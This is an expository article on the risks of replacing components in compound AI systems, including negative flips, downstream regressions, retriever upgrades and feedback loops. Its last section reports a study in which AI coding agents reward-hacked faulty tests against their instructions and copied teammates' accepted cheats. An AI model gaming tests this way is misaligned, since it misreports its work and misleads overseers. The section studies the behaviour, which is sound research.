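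A model that describes car damage should also decline to answer when a photograph doesn't show the car. Training it to decline is risky because it may then decline questions it used to answer correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) counts each of these lost answers and sets a limit on their number in advance.

Zhang's method, ReFrain, leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and adds a filter to its output. A small probe reads the scores that the model computes for its first token and estimates whether the question can be answered. If this estimate $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the filter replaces the answer with "none of the above". Otherwise the original answer stands. To choose the threshold, Zhang calculates the share of right answers that the filter would remove from a set $S$ of answerable calibration questions:

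$$L(\tau) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} c_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i < \tau]$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the model answered question $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and the last factor is 1 when the filter would replace the answer. $L(\tau)$ is a negative flip rate with all answerable questions as its denominator. ReFrain uses the highest threshold for which $L(\tau)$ stays within the limit. With 2,406 calibration questions, a limit of 0.5% allows the filter to replace up to 12 correct answers.

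Zhang first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B to answer multiple-choice questions about images. This corrected 57 wrong answers but made 29 correct ones wrong, and it reduced the model's rate of declining unanswerable questions from 56.4% to 54.6%. Zhang then compared ways to make the fine-tuned model abstain, using 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions.

| Method | Correctly declined (%) | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Kept of the 57 new right answers |
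|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention added | 54.6 | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| ReFrain, limit 0 | 61.9 | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| ReFrain, limit 0.5% | 74.1 | 8 | 0 | 55 |
| Training with an image–text matching signal (CLIP-UP EmbLoRA) | 64.7 | 62 | 41 | 40 |
| Plain training on abstention examples | 87.5 | 140 | 33 | 23 |

The matching-signal method lowered overall accuracy by only 0.4 points because its 41 corrections offset most of the 62 answers it lost. The threshold matters as much as the probe. At its standard threshold, the same probe declined 92.2% of unanswerable questions but removed 298 right answers.

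Zhang repeated the test on new images with all models and thresholds fixed. Neither version of ReFrain lost any right answers, and the 0.5% version declined 66.1% of unanswerable questions. However, plain abstention training did better than in the first test. It declined 4.9 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than ReFrain did, lost four right answers and corrected five wrong ones. On this evidence, ReFrain's advantage is that the operator can limit the number of lost right answers in advance, but plain training may still give the better model.

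A limit of zero doesn't guarantee that ReFrain loses no right answers. It lost two on one model and four on another, neither of which had the earlier fine-tuning. The tests used multiple-choice questions that displayed a "none of the above" option, whereas the photo model writes free text and would need a different way to decline. Because the probe reads the model's internal scores, the insurer would have to refit it after each round of fine-tuning.

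### When one improvement harms another

Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, argues that such conflicts are common. He considers five aims: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and reliable uncertainty estimates. For every pair, he gives examples of a method for one aim harming the other.

One standard way to protect privacy is to limit how much any single training example can change the model. Training scales down any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed size and adds random noise. Examples from a rare group tend to have larger errors and therefore larger gradients, so the limit reduces their influence most. If the insurer trained its photo model this way, the model could lose more accuracy on claims for unusual cars than on claims for common ones.

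Uncertainty estimates can lead to unfair results even when coverage is equal. If the ranges for roof claims contain the final cost too rarely, the insurer can calibrate roof claims separately and widen their ranges. But Cresswell cites evidence that people make better decisions with smaller prediction sets, so the wider ranges could leave handlers less accurate on roof claims than on car claims.

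In another of his examples, researchers tested six methods that make models robust against manipulated inputs. All six made it easier to tell whether a particular person's data had been in the training set.

Cresswell deliberately selects harmful interactions and acknowledges that helpful ones exist. The paper therefore shows that every pair of aims can conflict, but not how often conflicts occur or how large they usually are. In repeated fine-tuning, the conflict between replay and privacy is hard to avoid because the photographs that would best protect old skills belong to customers who may want them deleted. Where the insurer can measure both sides of a trade-off, it can set the acceptable loss before training starts, as Zhang did.

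## Replacing one part of a working system

Suppose the insurer replaces its photo model with a more accurate one. The old model wrote "large dent" for most door damage, and the cost model learned that a "large dent" usually means a new door. The new model writes "shallow crease, 30 cm", which is a better description, but such phrases were rare in the cost model's training data, so it now underestimates repair costs. The payments are therefore worse even though the photo model has improved.

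*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which correcting one component's mistake made an image-captioning system's output worse. In this system, a detector lists words for what the picture shows, a language model turns the words into possible captions without access to the picture, and a third component picks the caption that fits best. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed "computer". When the researchers removed that word, the language model wrote about a person instead, because it assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses.

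*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that improving one model can make a downstream model worse, even after developers retrain everything downstream on the new output. The paper calls an update a self-defeating improvement if it lowers a model's own test error but raises the downstream model's error despite this retraining. It was the first detailed study of the problem in a system of several models, although it cites earlier work in which a technique that improved an image classifier made its features less useful for other tasks.

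### Where an improvement can get lost

Take an upstream model $v$ that feeds a downstream model $w$, and let $R(w \circ v)$ be the expected error of the final output. Wu and colleagues compare it with $R^*$, the lowest error that any system could reach, and split the difference into three parts:

$$R(w \circ v) - R^* = \underbrace{R(w^\dagger \circ v) - R^*}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{R(w_H^\dagger \circ v) - R(w^\dagger \circ v)}_{\text{downstream approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(w \circ v) - R(w_H^\dagger \circ v)}_{\text{downstream estimation error}}$$

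Here $w^\dagger$ is the best possible downstream model for $v$'s output, $w_H^\dagger$ is the best model of the type the developers use, and $w$ is the model that training produced. If an update to $v$ makes the final output worse, at least one of the three parts must have grown.

Upstream error grows when the new output lacks information that the downstream model needs. Wu and colleagues give the example of an image model that learns to tell cats from dogs. An improved version might represent all dogs nearly the same way, which is fine for its own task but useless to a downstream model that has to distinguish breeds.

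Downstream approximation error grows when the downstream model is too simple to use the better output. Suppose the photo model produced a damage score instead of a description, and the cost model multiplied it by a single price. The old score happened to rise in proportion to repair costs. The new score measures the size of a dent exactly, but costs jump once a dent is so large that the garage has to replace the panel. Retraining the cost model can change the price, but no single price can account for that jump.

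Downstream estimation error grows when the downstream model could use the better output but has too few examples to learn how. If the old photo model distinguished 20 kinds of damage and the new one distinguishes 200, 1,000 closed claims contain on average 5 examples of each kind instead of 50.

When two upstream models feed a third, Wu and colleagues split off a further part of the upstream error, the compatibility error. It arises because the best version of one upstream model depends on what the other one does. Suppose two models estimate repair costs, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of €100, and their errors are always exactly opposite. The average of the two estimates is then always right. The first supplier improves its model and halves the typical error to €50, but the errors no longer have anything to do with those of the second model. After retraining, the best combination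 gives the new model a weight of 80% and has a typical error of

$$\sqrt{(0.8 \times 50)^2 + (0.2 \times 100)^2} \approx 45 \text{ euros}$$

The system made no errors until one of its parts improved. Compatibility error can also grow if an updated model becomes more like its partner, because the two then give the downstream model less independent information.

### Better distances, worse detection of cars

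Wu and colleagues tested this on a system like one a self-driving car might use. One model compares images from two cameras and estimates each point's disparity, or how far the point shifts between the images. Software converts the disparities into a three-dimensional cloud of points, and separate detectors search it for cars and pedestrians.

Disparity matters because depth equals a camera constant divided by disparity. With a constant of 400, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and a point 40 metres away has 10 pixels. If the model underestimates disparity by one pixel, it places the nearby point 0.3 metres too far away and the distant one 4.4 metres too far.

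The researchers trained the first version of the model to minimise errors in depth, which put extra weight on distant points. They trained the second version to minimise errors in disparity, the measure they also used to score the model. The average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. The improvement came from points within 20 metres, where the error fell from 1.32 to 1.21. Beyond 40 metres, the error rose from 1.12 to 1.20.

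Most cars in the test were fairly far away. After retraining, average precision for cars, a score that rewards finding objects without false alarms, fell from 39.91 to 38.75 with a detector called Point-RCNN and from 33.64 to 32.78 with a second detector. The differences are small and the paper gives no error bars, but both detectors' scores also fell by about a point when measured on a view from above. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to upstream error, because the new model mainly reduces errors that matter less for finding cars.

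Point-RCNN's score for pedestrians fell from 34.42 to 27.64 with the new disparity model, even though the test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new disparities were better. The researchers had trained the detector on pedestrians at all distances, and the distant ones now looked noisier, which made it harder for the detector to learn what a person looks like. When they trained it on nearby pedestrians only, the new disparity model raised the score from 30.53 to 34.20, so the earlier drop had come from the downstream detector.

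That explains the loss but barely fixes it. The score of 34.20 is still slightly below the 34.42 from the old disparity model and a detector trained on everyone, and a car also has to detect people more than 20 metres away. The second detector did improve, from 43.02 originally to 46.14 with the new disparities and training on nearby people.

### Swapping a robot's skills

Qin, Luan and colleagues measured what happens when a robot gets a new version of one skill (*Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, 2026). Their simulated two-armed robot puts a peg into a hole in four phases: reach, grasp, lift and place. Each phase has its own learned controller. The researchers trained four versions of each controller, which differed only in the random numbers used in training, and then swapped versions of one controller at a time without retraining the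 others.

Each of the 16 controllers first attempted the whole task alone. One version of the reaching controller succeeded in 88.0% of attempts, and no other controller exceeded 32.0%. Including that version in a combination changed the combination's success rate by up to 52 percentage points. But the average effect across all replacements of the reaching controller was close to zero, because the gains from adding the good version cancelled the losses from removing it. An operator who looked only at the average would conclude that replacing this part makes no difference.

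A good controller helps only if the robot gets far enough to use it. On a second task, opening a door, one combination of controllers always failed. Replacing its grasping controller with a better one raised the success rate to 83.3%. Replacing its placing controller with one that had 80.0% success alone left the rate at zero, because the robot had already failed before the last phase began.

These versions are independent replacements rather than planned upgrades, and the experiment used no real robot. The experiment also shows that a better part usually improved the whole. But accepting every controller whose solo success was no more than five points below the old one's would have let through 11 of 48 replacements that failed to improve the combination, nearly all of which made it worse.

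### Upgrading a retriever

A retriever can find more relevant documents overall and still miss some that the one it replaced found. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, an older method that matches words, with three neural retrievers. Their 11,505 questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which draw on Wikipedia, and FiQA, which is about finance. A search counted as successful if it returned at least one relevant passage.

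Every replacement increased the number of successful searches on every collection but also caused negative flips. When the retriever returned only one passage, the new version failed on 8.6% to 37.5% of the searches where BM25 had succeeded. With ten passages, it failed on 1.9% to 12.4%. The success criterion is lenient for HotpotQA, whose questions require several passages. When Irankhah and Arif required the retriever to return all of them, this failure rate on HotpotQA rose from about 2% to between 12.3% and 17.3%.

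Losing a passage doesn't always turn a right answer into a wrong one. When a small language model answered HotpotQA questions from the retrieved passages, this happened on only 15–21% of the questions where retrieval had got worse, mainly because the model had already got most of them wrong with BM25's passages. Of the 79 it had answered correctly with BM25, it got 76 wrong after the upgrade. A stronger model would have more right answers to lose, so the same upgrade might reduce its accuracy more.

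An operator can keep some of the old behaviour by mixing the two rankings. The simplest way is to take passages alternately from each. Another, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each passage $d$ the score

$$\mathrm{score}(d) = \sum_{r} \frac{1}{60 + \mathrm{rank}_r(d)}$$

where the sum runs over the rankings that contain the passage. The table shows lost searches, then net gain (new successes minus losses), when the system returns ten passages.

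| Collection and new retriever | New retriever alone | Rank fusion | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, BGE | 97 / +1,177 | 23 / +873 | 48 / +1,024 |
| Natural Questions, E5 | 63 / +1,359 | 12 / +997 | 32 / +1,205 |
| HotpotQA, BGE | 143 / +604 | 24 / +677 | 40 / +669 |
| HotpotQA, E5 | 156 / +589 | 31 / +645 | 37 / +671 |
| FiQA, BGE | 28 / +156 | 6 / +137 | 17 / +143 |
| FiQA, E5 | 38 / +127 | 15 / +120 | 20 / +115 |

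On Natural Questions, rank fusion of BM25 and BGE avoided 74 losses but reduced the net gain by about a quarter. The formula can score a passage that both retrievers rank low above one that only BGE ranks high. A passage that both rank fiftieth scores 2/110, or 0.018, while one that BGE ranks first and BM25 doesn't list scores 1/61, or 0.016. BM25 succeeded on less than half of these questions, so its ranking often pushed out a good passage. On HotpotQA, where BM25 succeeded on 88% of questions, fusion reduced losses and increased the net gain. Keeping all ten passages from each retriever avoids every loss by this measure, but the language model then has to read up to twenty.

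### What happens to the old index

Replacing a neural retriever also makes its stored data obsolete. The retriever's embedding model turns each document into a vector, and an index stores the vectors. A new model's vectors don't match the old ones, so the operator has to process every document again. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, proposed converting the new model's query vectors to match the old ones instead, so that the old index could stay in use. The system retained 95–99% of the recall of a complete rebuild, where recall is the share of relevant documents the system finds.

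*When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong comparison, because an operator who does nothing still has the old model. In one typical upgrade, the old model had a recall of 0.8335 and the new one 0.8805, so an adapter had to retain 94.7% of the new model's recall just to match the old model. The best of five kinds of adapter retained 64%. Across 15 upgrades, adapters beat the old model in only one, by a margin too small to matter.

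It worked much better to retrieve candidates for each query from the old index and have the new model process and re-rank only those. In the same upgrade, recall came within 0.0023 of the new model's recall after the system had processed 26.4% of the documents. This only postpones the rest of the work, because the operator can't retire the old index until the new model has processed everything.

### Predicting which answers a new version will lose

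An operator who could predict which questions a new language model would get wrong could send those questions to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested this in August 2026 on the version updates described in the first section. They compared the new model's confidence with several measures of how much the two versions disagree, such as the difference in the probability each version assigns to the same text.

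None of these signals worked best everywhere. Confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. Measures of disagreement more often helped with harder mathematics and programming, but the best one varied from update to update, and combining several rarely helped. Finding lost answers is also harder in use than in a test, because the operator doesn't know which questions the old version would have answered correctly. On one set of exam questions, confidence ranked lost answers above the others 82–85% of the time when the researchers considered only questions the old version got right. Over all questions, this fell to 59–63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

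Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In one programming test, this recovered 29% of the lost answers and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points. In two other examples, it recovered 31% and 40% but brought no clear net gain, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have got right. The researchers chose the signals after seeing the results, so an operator should expect smaller gains. The operator would also have to keep the old model running, which a supplier may not allow.

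### Testing the old part against the new one

The safest way to find out what a replacement does is to run both versions of the whole system on the same cases and leave everything else unchanged. Suppose the insurer does this with 1,000 closed claims. The new photo model corrects 50 wrong estimates and spoils 30 right ones, so accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. With $F$ corrected and $R$ spoiled cases out of $n$, the 95% interval for the net gain is approximately

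$$(F - R) \pm 1.96\sqrt{F + R - \frac{(F-R)^2}{n}}$$

which gives 20 ± 17 claims here. The improvement is probably real. If the insurer had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 claims, the interval would have been about 20 ± 34, and the test would have settled nothing. A paired test also identifies the 30 spoiled claims, so staff can check whether they have something in common.

Few published comparisons meet this standard. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, examined 94 records of replacements and diagnostic tests in language-model agents. Only 33 compared results on the complete task, and 14 of those reported the uncertainty of the difference. They selected these records for particular purposes, so the shares may not hold for the whole field.

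They also warn against changing two things at once. If $\mu(d, r)$ is the success rate with decision component $d$ and response $r$, the gain from replacing both is

$$\mu(d_1, r_1) - \mu(d_0, r_0) = [\mu(d_1, r_1) - \mu(d_0, r_1)] + [\mu(d_0, r_1) - \mu(d_0, r_0)]$$

Separating the effect of a new component from the effect of a new response requires a third test, which pairs the old component with the new response. In one study, developers added a monitor that warned an agent about faults and told it how to recover. The agent completed more tasks, but when the developers moved the same number of warnings to other points in the run, the original timing was better by only 0.9 points (interval −4.4 to 6.1). The benefit came from the recovery advice, so a monitor with better timing might have added little.

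Testing one replacement at a time is practical in ordinary operation. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) reports on twelve months of running compound systems in a company and recommends swapping one model while keeping the others fixed. A less demanding check, made before the new component is activated, can catch the more obvious faults. In an experiment described in *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), software compared each new component's interface, permissions and behaviour with those of the old one. It stopped 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 sound ones.

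### Setting a limit on negative flips

An operator can refuse any update that gets more than a certain share of previously right answers wrong. In the insurer's test, the new photo model got 30 of 800 previously right estimates wrong, or 3.75%. With a limit of 2%, the insurer would keep the old model and forgo a net gain of 20 right estimates per 1,000 claims until the supplier delivered a better version.

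The limit shouldn't be zero, because almost any change causes some flips. When Irankhah and Arif slightly adjusted one setting of BM25, 20 to 23 of its 1,600 previously successful searches on Natural Questions failed. Every flip also counts equally toward the limit, whether an estimate moves from just inside the 10% tolerance to just outside it or misses a damaged engine, so the insurer may want a separate, stricter limit for expensive errors.

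### Training the new model to agree with the old one

Developers can also reduce negative flips during training. One common method, focal distillation, penalises the new model for departing from the old one, especially where the old one was right:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FD}} = \sum_i \big[\alpha + \beta\, c_i\big]\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance between the two models' outputs for example $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the old model got that example right and 0 otherwise. $\alpha$ sets how strongly training pushes the new model to match the old one on every example, and $\beta$ sets how much stronger that push is on examples the old model got right.

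*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* presents a method for image classifiers that have to learn new categories. Adding categories reduces the margins of the old ones, so small changes can push an image into the wrong category. During training, the method adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories, so the model has to learn to recognise the old categories by a wider margin. It keeps that margin when the bonus is removed after training. Because this puts the new categories at a disadvantage, the model also learns to imitate a second reference model, which has learned all the categories in the ordinary way.

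The table shows results on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The old model covered half of these categories. Each cell gives the overall error rate, then the share of test images from the old categories that became negative flips, both as percentages.

| Training of the new model | Same network design | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9 / 9.2 | 26.4 / 6.1 |
| Focal distillation (PCT-KL) | 32.7 / 8.1 | 26.0 / 5.2 |
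| Imitating a group of models (ELODI) | 32.1 / 7.6 | 24.4 / 4.3 |
| Margin preserving, first variant | 32.8 / 6.1 | 25.0 / 3.8 |
| Margin preserving, second variant | 34.1 / 6.0 | 25.5 / 3.5 |

The first margin-preserving variant cut flips by a third or more without raising the error rate above that of ordinary training. It was about 0.6 points less accurate than ELODI, the most accurate method here. With the same network design, the second variant avoided hardly any more flips than the first, and its error rate was 1.3 points higher. Training also takes more computation because the developers have to train the extra reference model, though ELODI needs eight new models.

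### Blending the old and new weights

A simpler method works after training. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, fine-tune the old model on the old and new data together, which avoids much of the forgetting that training on new data alone can cause. They then mix the weights of the two versions:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

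A larger $\alpha$ means fewer flips but less improvement. If customers complain, the operator can change $\alpha$ within minutes, without retraining. The blended model takes no more compute to run than either original.

The researchers tested this on three text-classification tasks. When the update only added more examples, ordinary retraining produced negative flips on 3.0–3.4% of all test cases, compared with 0.8–1.5% for the blended models. Accuracy was unchanged on two tasks and 0.7 points lower on the third. When the update added new categories, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Flips dropped by more than half on two tasks but not at all on the third, because an old model that has never learned a category makes the blend less likely to predict it.

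Blending works only if the new model started from the old one, so that their weights are still similar. Qin and colleagues blended independently trained robot controllers, and the mixtures near the midpoint failed almost every time. The insurer therefore can't blend models from two suppliers, and it can't blend closed models at all. Schumann and colleagues also tested only classifiers, not models that write text.

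### Choosing which combinations to retest

A library with four versions of each of four skills allows 256 combinations, and testing all of them after every update is a lot of work. For ordinary software, tools reduce this work by selecting only the tests that depend on the changed code. This fails for learned models. Qin and colleagues found that such a tool selects either no tests, because the program code is the same, or all of them, because the weights file has changed.

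They also tried to identify important controllers by how differently they behaved from the others, but the best reaching controller ranked only third of four. What worked better was to test each controller alone once and reuse the result:

1. If the old and new controllers' solo success rates differ by at least 10 points, accept or reject the replacement on that basis.
2. If they differ by less, test the whole combination, and accept the replacement if success falls by no more than 5 points.

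This procedure agreed with the reference label in 39 of 48 updates (81.25%) and required full tests for half of them. Testing every combination agreed in 75%. Full testing seems to do worse because the reference label counted any drop as a failure, while the rule for accepting a replacement tolerated drops of up to five points. The selective procedure happened to reject three of those small drops. Three cases are too few to show that it is better than full testing, but the result suggests that the robot's operator could have skipped half the full tests without a noticeable loss.

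The saving reduces safety, because the procedure let through nine of the 24 updates that the reference label counted as failures. Each of the nine lowered success by less than five points or left it unchanged, but several such losses in a row could add up. The operator should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed older one, not just its immediate predecessor.

The claims assistant has few combinations, and its fixed order makes some tests easier. If the insurer replaces the checking model, it can test the new one on recorded descriptions and estimates, because the earlier steps haven't changed. Replacing the photo model changes the input to every later step, so the insurer has to test the whole chain to see how payments are affected.

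## When models feed on each other's output

Suppose a model writes a summary of each claim, and the next time the customer calls, another model reads that summary and writes a new one. This feedback loop keeps changing the summary but leaves the models' weights fixed, so the insurer can undo its effects by going back to the original documents. The claims assistant contains a different kind of loop, in which the payments on closed claims become training data for the models that helped set them. This loop changes the models themselves, so a mistake can affect later claims even after someone has corrected the file it came from.

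### Describing and redrawing a picture 100 times

*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) studies a loop between an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, and an image-describing model, LLaVA, both with fixed weights. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a text, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and that description became the next text. The researchers ran the loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 varied starting texts. They did this at seven temperatures, for a total of 700 runs. Temperature controls how much chance enters LLaVA's choice of words.

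The original subject usually disappeared. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. This is probably because 50 words leave out most of a picture, so the generator fills the gaps with whatever usually goes with those words. If each round kept 90% of the original details, only 12% would remain after 20 rounds. Hintze and colleagues compare this to experiments in which people retold a story from memory, one after another, and it gradually changed into what they expected.

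### How far the runs converged

According to the paper's abstract, all runs converged to "nearly identical visuals". The main evidence comes from k-means clustering, which sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. But k-means always returns as many groups as the researcher requests, even from data with no natural groups. Hintze and colleagues chose the number by looking for the point where adding more groups stopped improving the fit much.

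This gave 14 to 20 groups for each temperature separately, but only 12 for all temperatures together. The combined set can't contain fewer distinct motifs than any one temperature does, so 12 is not a literal count of the motifs that runs end on. Some groups are also very broad, such as the one for homes and food. A stronger test would sort the starting texts in the same way, to show how much of the grouping the loop produced.

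The runs didn't stabilise either. On a scale where 0 means the same meaning, successive descriptions still differed by 0.13 to 0.22 after the first 20 rounds, depending on the temperature. When the researchers extended some runs, the picture sometimes switched from one motif to another, though they didn't analyse this systematically. Some subjects do recur in the final pictures, including many bridges, lone trees and rooms with three tall windows. The experiment therefore supports a drift towards a limited range of stock images, but not total convergence.

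The researchers also tried every combination of four generators and four describers. The choice of describer explained 13.6% of the variance in how much the text changed from one round to the next, and the choice of generator explained 0.2%. About 85% of the variance was unrelated to either choice. The measure uses only the descriptions, so a describer's writing style affects it directly, and the comparison therefore favours the describer.

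All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The instruction to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms" may also have made dramatic lighthouses more likely. A newer model that wrote longer, plainer descriptions would probably lose less in each round.

### How the people in pictures change after one round

A single round of describing a picture and redrawing it can change who appears in it. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used two sets of photographs: PHASE, which shows everyday scenes, and RAF-DB, which shows close-ups of faces. A newer version of LLaVA described the activity or emotion in each photograph, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew a new picture from the description. The researchers stopped after one round because further rounds changed little. The table shows percentages,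 and the sports figures are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Pictures | People who appear to be | Original photographs | Redrawn pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance and music (PHASE) | Female | 22.80 | 66.24 |
| Dance and music (PHASE) | Young | 33.05 | 85.78 |
| Sports (PHASE) | Female | 9 | 20 |
| Happy faces (RAF-DB) | Female | 59.14 | 91.96 |
| Happy faces (RAF-DB) | Asian | 16.37 | 0.65 |

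Some of these changes match stereotypes, such as the link between women and happiness, but others don't. For example, the share of women in sports pictures doubled.

The instructions probably account for much of the change. They told LLaVA to concentrate on the activity or emotion and ignore everything else, so it mostly wrote "person" or "they". Stable Diffusion received no information about sex or age and had to supply both. The experiment therefore mainly measures whom Stable Diffusion draws when a description omits these details. Descriptions that included them would probably have preserved more of them.

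The labels before and after the round also came from different annotators. Dogan and colleagues used the datasets' own annotations for the original photographs, but for the redrawn pictures they had LLaVA choose the sex, age group and ethnicity from a list. Part of the measured change could therefore be a difference between annotators, which they could have estimated by having LLaVA label the original photographs too.

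That difference is unlikely to explain the largest changes. If the share of women in dance and music pictures had stayed at 22.80%, LLaVA would have had to label at least 56% of the men as women to reach 66.24%. Age is harder to judge from a picture, so the shifts in age are less certain.

The round also affected how often LLaVA recognised the emotion or activity. For happy faces in RAF-DB, its success rate fell from 83% to 47% for men and from 85% to 53% for women. An answer counted as right if it matched the original photograph's label. A failure could therefore mean that the description had left out the happiness, that the generator had drawn it badly, or that LLaVA had misread the new face.

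In PHASE, recognition of happiness hardly changed for men but fell from 88% to 81% for women. Recognition of sports rose from 71% to 84% for men and from 67% to 76% for women, perhaps because the generator produces typical sports scenes that are easy to recognise. The gap between men and women in sports recognition doubled.

An insurer that has to delete its customers' photographs might be tempted to keep versions that an image generator has redrawn from descriptions, and use those for training. The redrawn pictures would show the damage described, but on the kinds of cars the generator usually draws.

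### One source that returns as several

Loops that carry text can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a customer says on the phone that a headlamp was already cracked before a storm. One model includes this in a summary of the call, a claims handler quotes the summary in a note, and another model copies the note into the claim's history. The model that checks the claim then receives three documents that mention the crack, all based on the same phone call.

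If such statements are right 80% of the time, and a crack was as likely as not beforehand, the three documents together support a probability of only 80%, because nobody has looked at the headlamp again. Treating them as independent evidence would wrongly raise the figure to 98%. This resembles the problem of correlated errors among checking models, except that the copies here are always right or wrong together.

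Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, propose counting observations instead of reports. If the sources are independent and their reliability is known, their rule reduces to

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1 \mid T)}{P(Y=0 \mid T)} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_{e \in E(T)} \lambda_e$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the statement is true, $T$ is the set of documents, and $\pi$ is the probability that $Y = 1$ before reading them. $E(T)$ is the set of distinct observations behind the documents, and $\lambda_e$ is the log odds that observation $e$ contributes. A copy adds a document to $T$ but nothing to $E(T)$, so the result stays the same. In the paper, each source's reliability comes from its record. A source with seven right reports and one wrong counts as 80% reliable.

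The researchers trained two models with about 4 billion parameters to follow this rule. Their prompts stated which earlier report each report came from. The training used groups of matching cases and penalised a model in three situations:

- its answer changed when someone added only copies or irrelevant observations;
- a new observation changed its answer by the wrong amount, whatever copies or other observations came before it;
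- its answer depended on the order of the reports.

For comparison, they trained the same models only to give the right probability in individual cases. The table shows errors in log-odds, the unit used in the formula above.

| Model and training | Error in responding to new evidence | Shift after eight copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 0.68 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, provenance-aware | 0.40 | 0.09 |
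| Phi-4-mini, ordinary | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| Phi-4-mini, provenance-aware | 0.41 | 0.12 |

The new training reduced the first error by 41–44% and the shift by 89–91%. A shift of 1.01 raises a probability from 50% to 73%, while a shift of 0.09 raises it to 52%.

A model could also resist copies by ignoring every later report, so Huang and colleagues checked for this. They compared pairs of reports with the same author and the same content, one a copy and the other a new measurement. The difference between Qwen3-4B's answers to the two reports was only about 3% of what it should have been after ordinary training, and 78% after provenance-aware training.

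In a feedback loop simulation, the model's confidence determined how many simulated people repeated its report in each of three rounds. Provenance-aware training lowered three measures of error by 65–91%. All the tests used artificial yes-or-no questions. The provenance-aware models trained on 13 versions of each case instead of 7, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training data.

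The method assumes a complete and correct record of who copied whom, which is often hard to get. An insurer with such a record may not need to train a model. Its software could give every statement an identifier when it first enters the file, keep the identifier with every copy, and pass each statement to the checking model only once.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Shared files can also spread behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to work around the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by writing code that returned the expected answer for that one test. Exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing result is called reward hacking.

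The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents from six commercial models, although about 16,000 of them were sessions of one model, gpt-5.6-luna. In most experiments, an agent could read a record of its teammates' programs. Software labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

Ninety-four percent of agents with an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. This comparison overstates the effect of the cheat, because the team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. A fairer test changed only the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

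| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 9 | 17 |
| One | 96 | 86 | 58 |
| Three | 100 | 94 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When the record included an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Such differences between models may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

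An accepted cheat shows other agents that the system tolerates cheating and gives them code that works, and both seem to matter. When the record also included an audit that reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then had the cheat in their record cheated too. Rejected cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could read the method, and Vaid didn't test whether deleting them would stop the spread.

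Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When the cheat in the record had no label, 20% of agents cheated after an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. A second warning reduced cheating further. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

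Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could read the code of six neighbours, and set up one agent to cheat in every round. The share of cheating agents grew from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it grew to 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for other agents. Some of that difference may arise because neighbours faced the same problem, and some problems are easier to cheat on. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of cause and effect.

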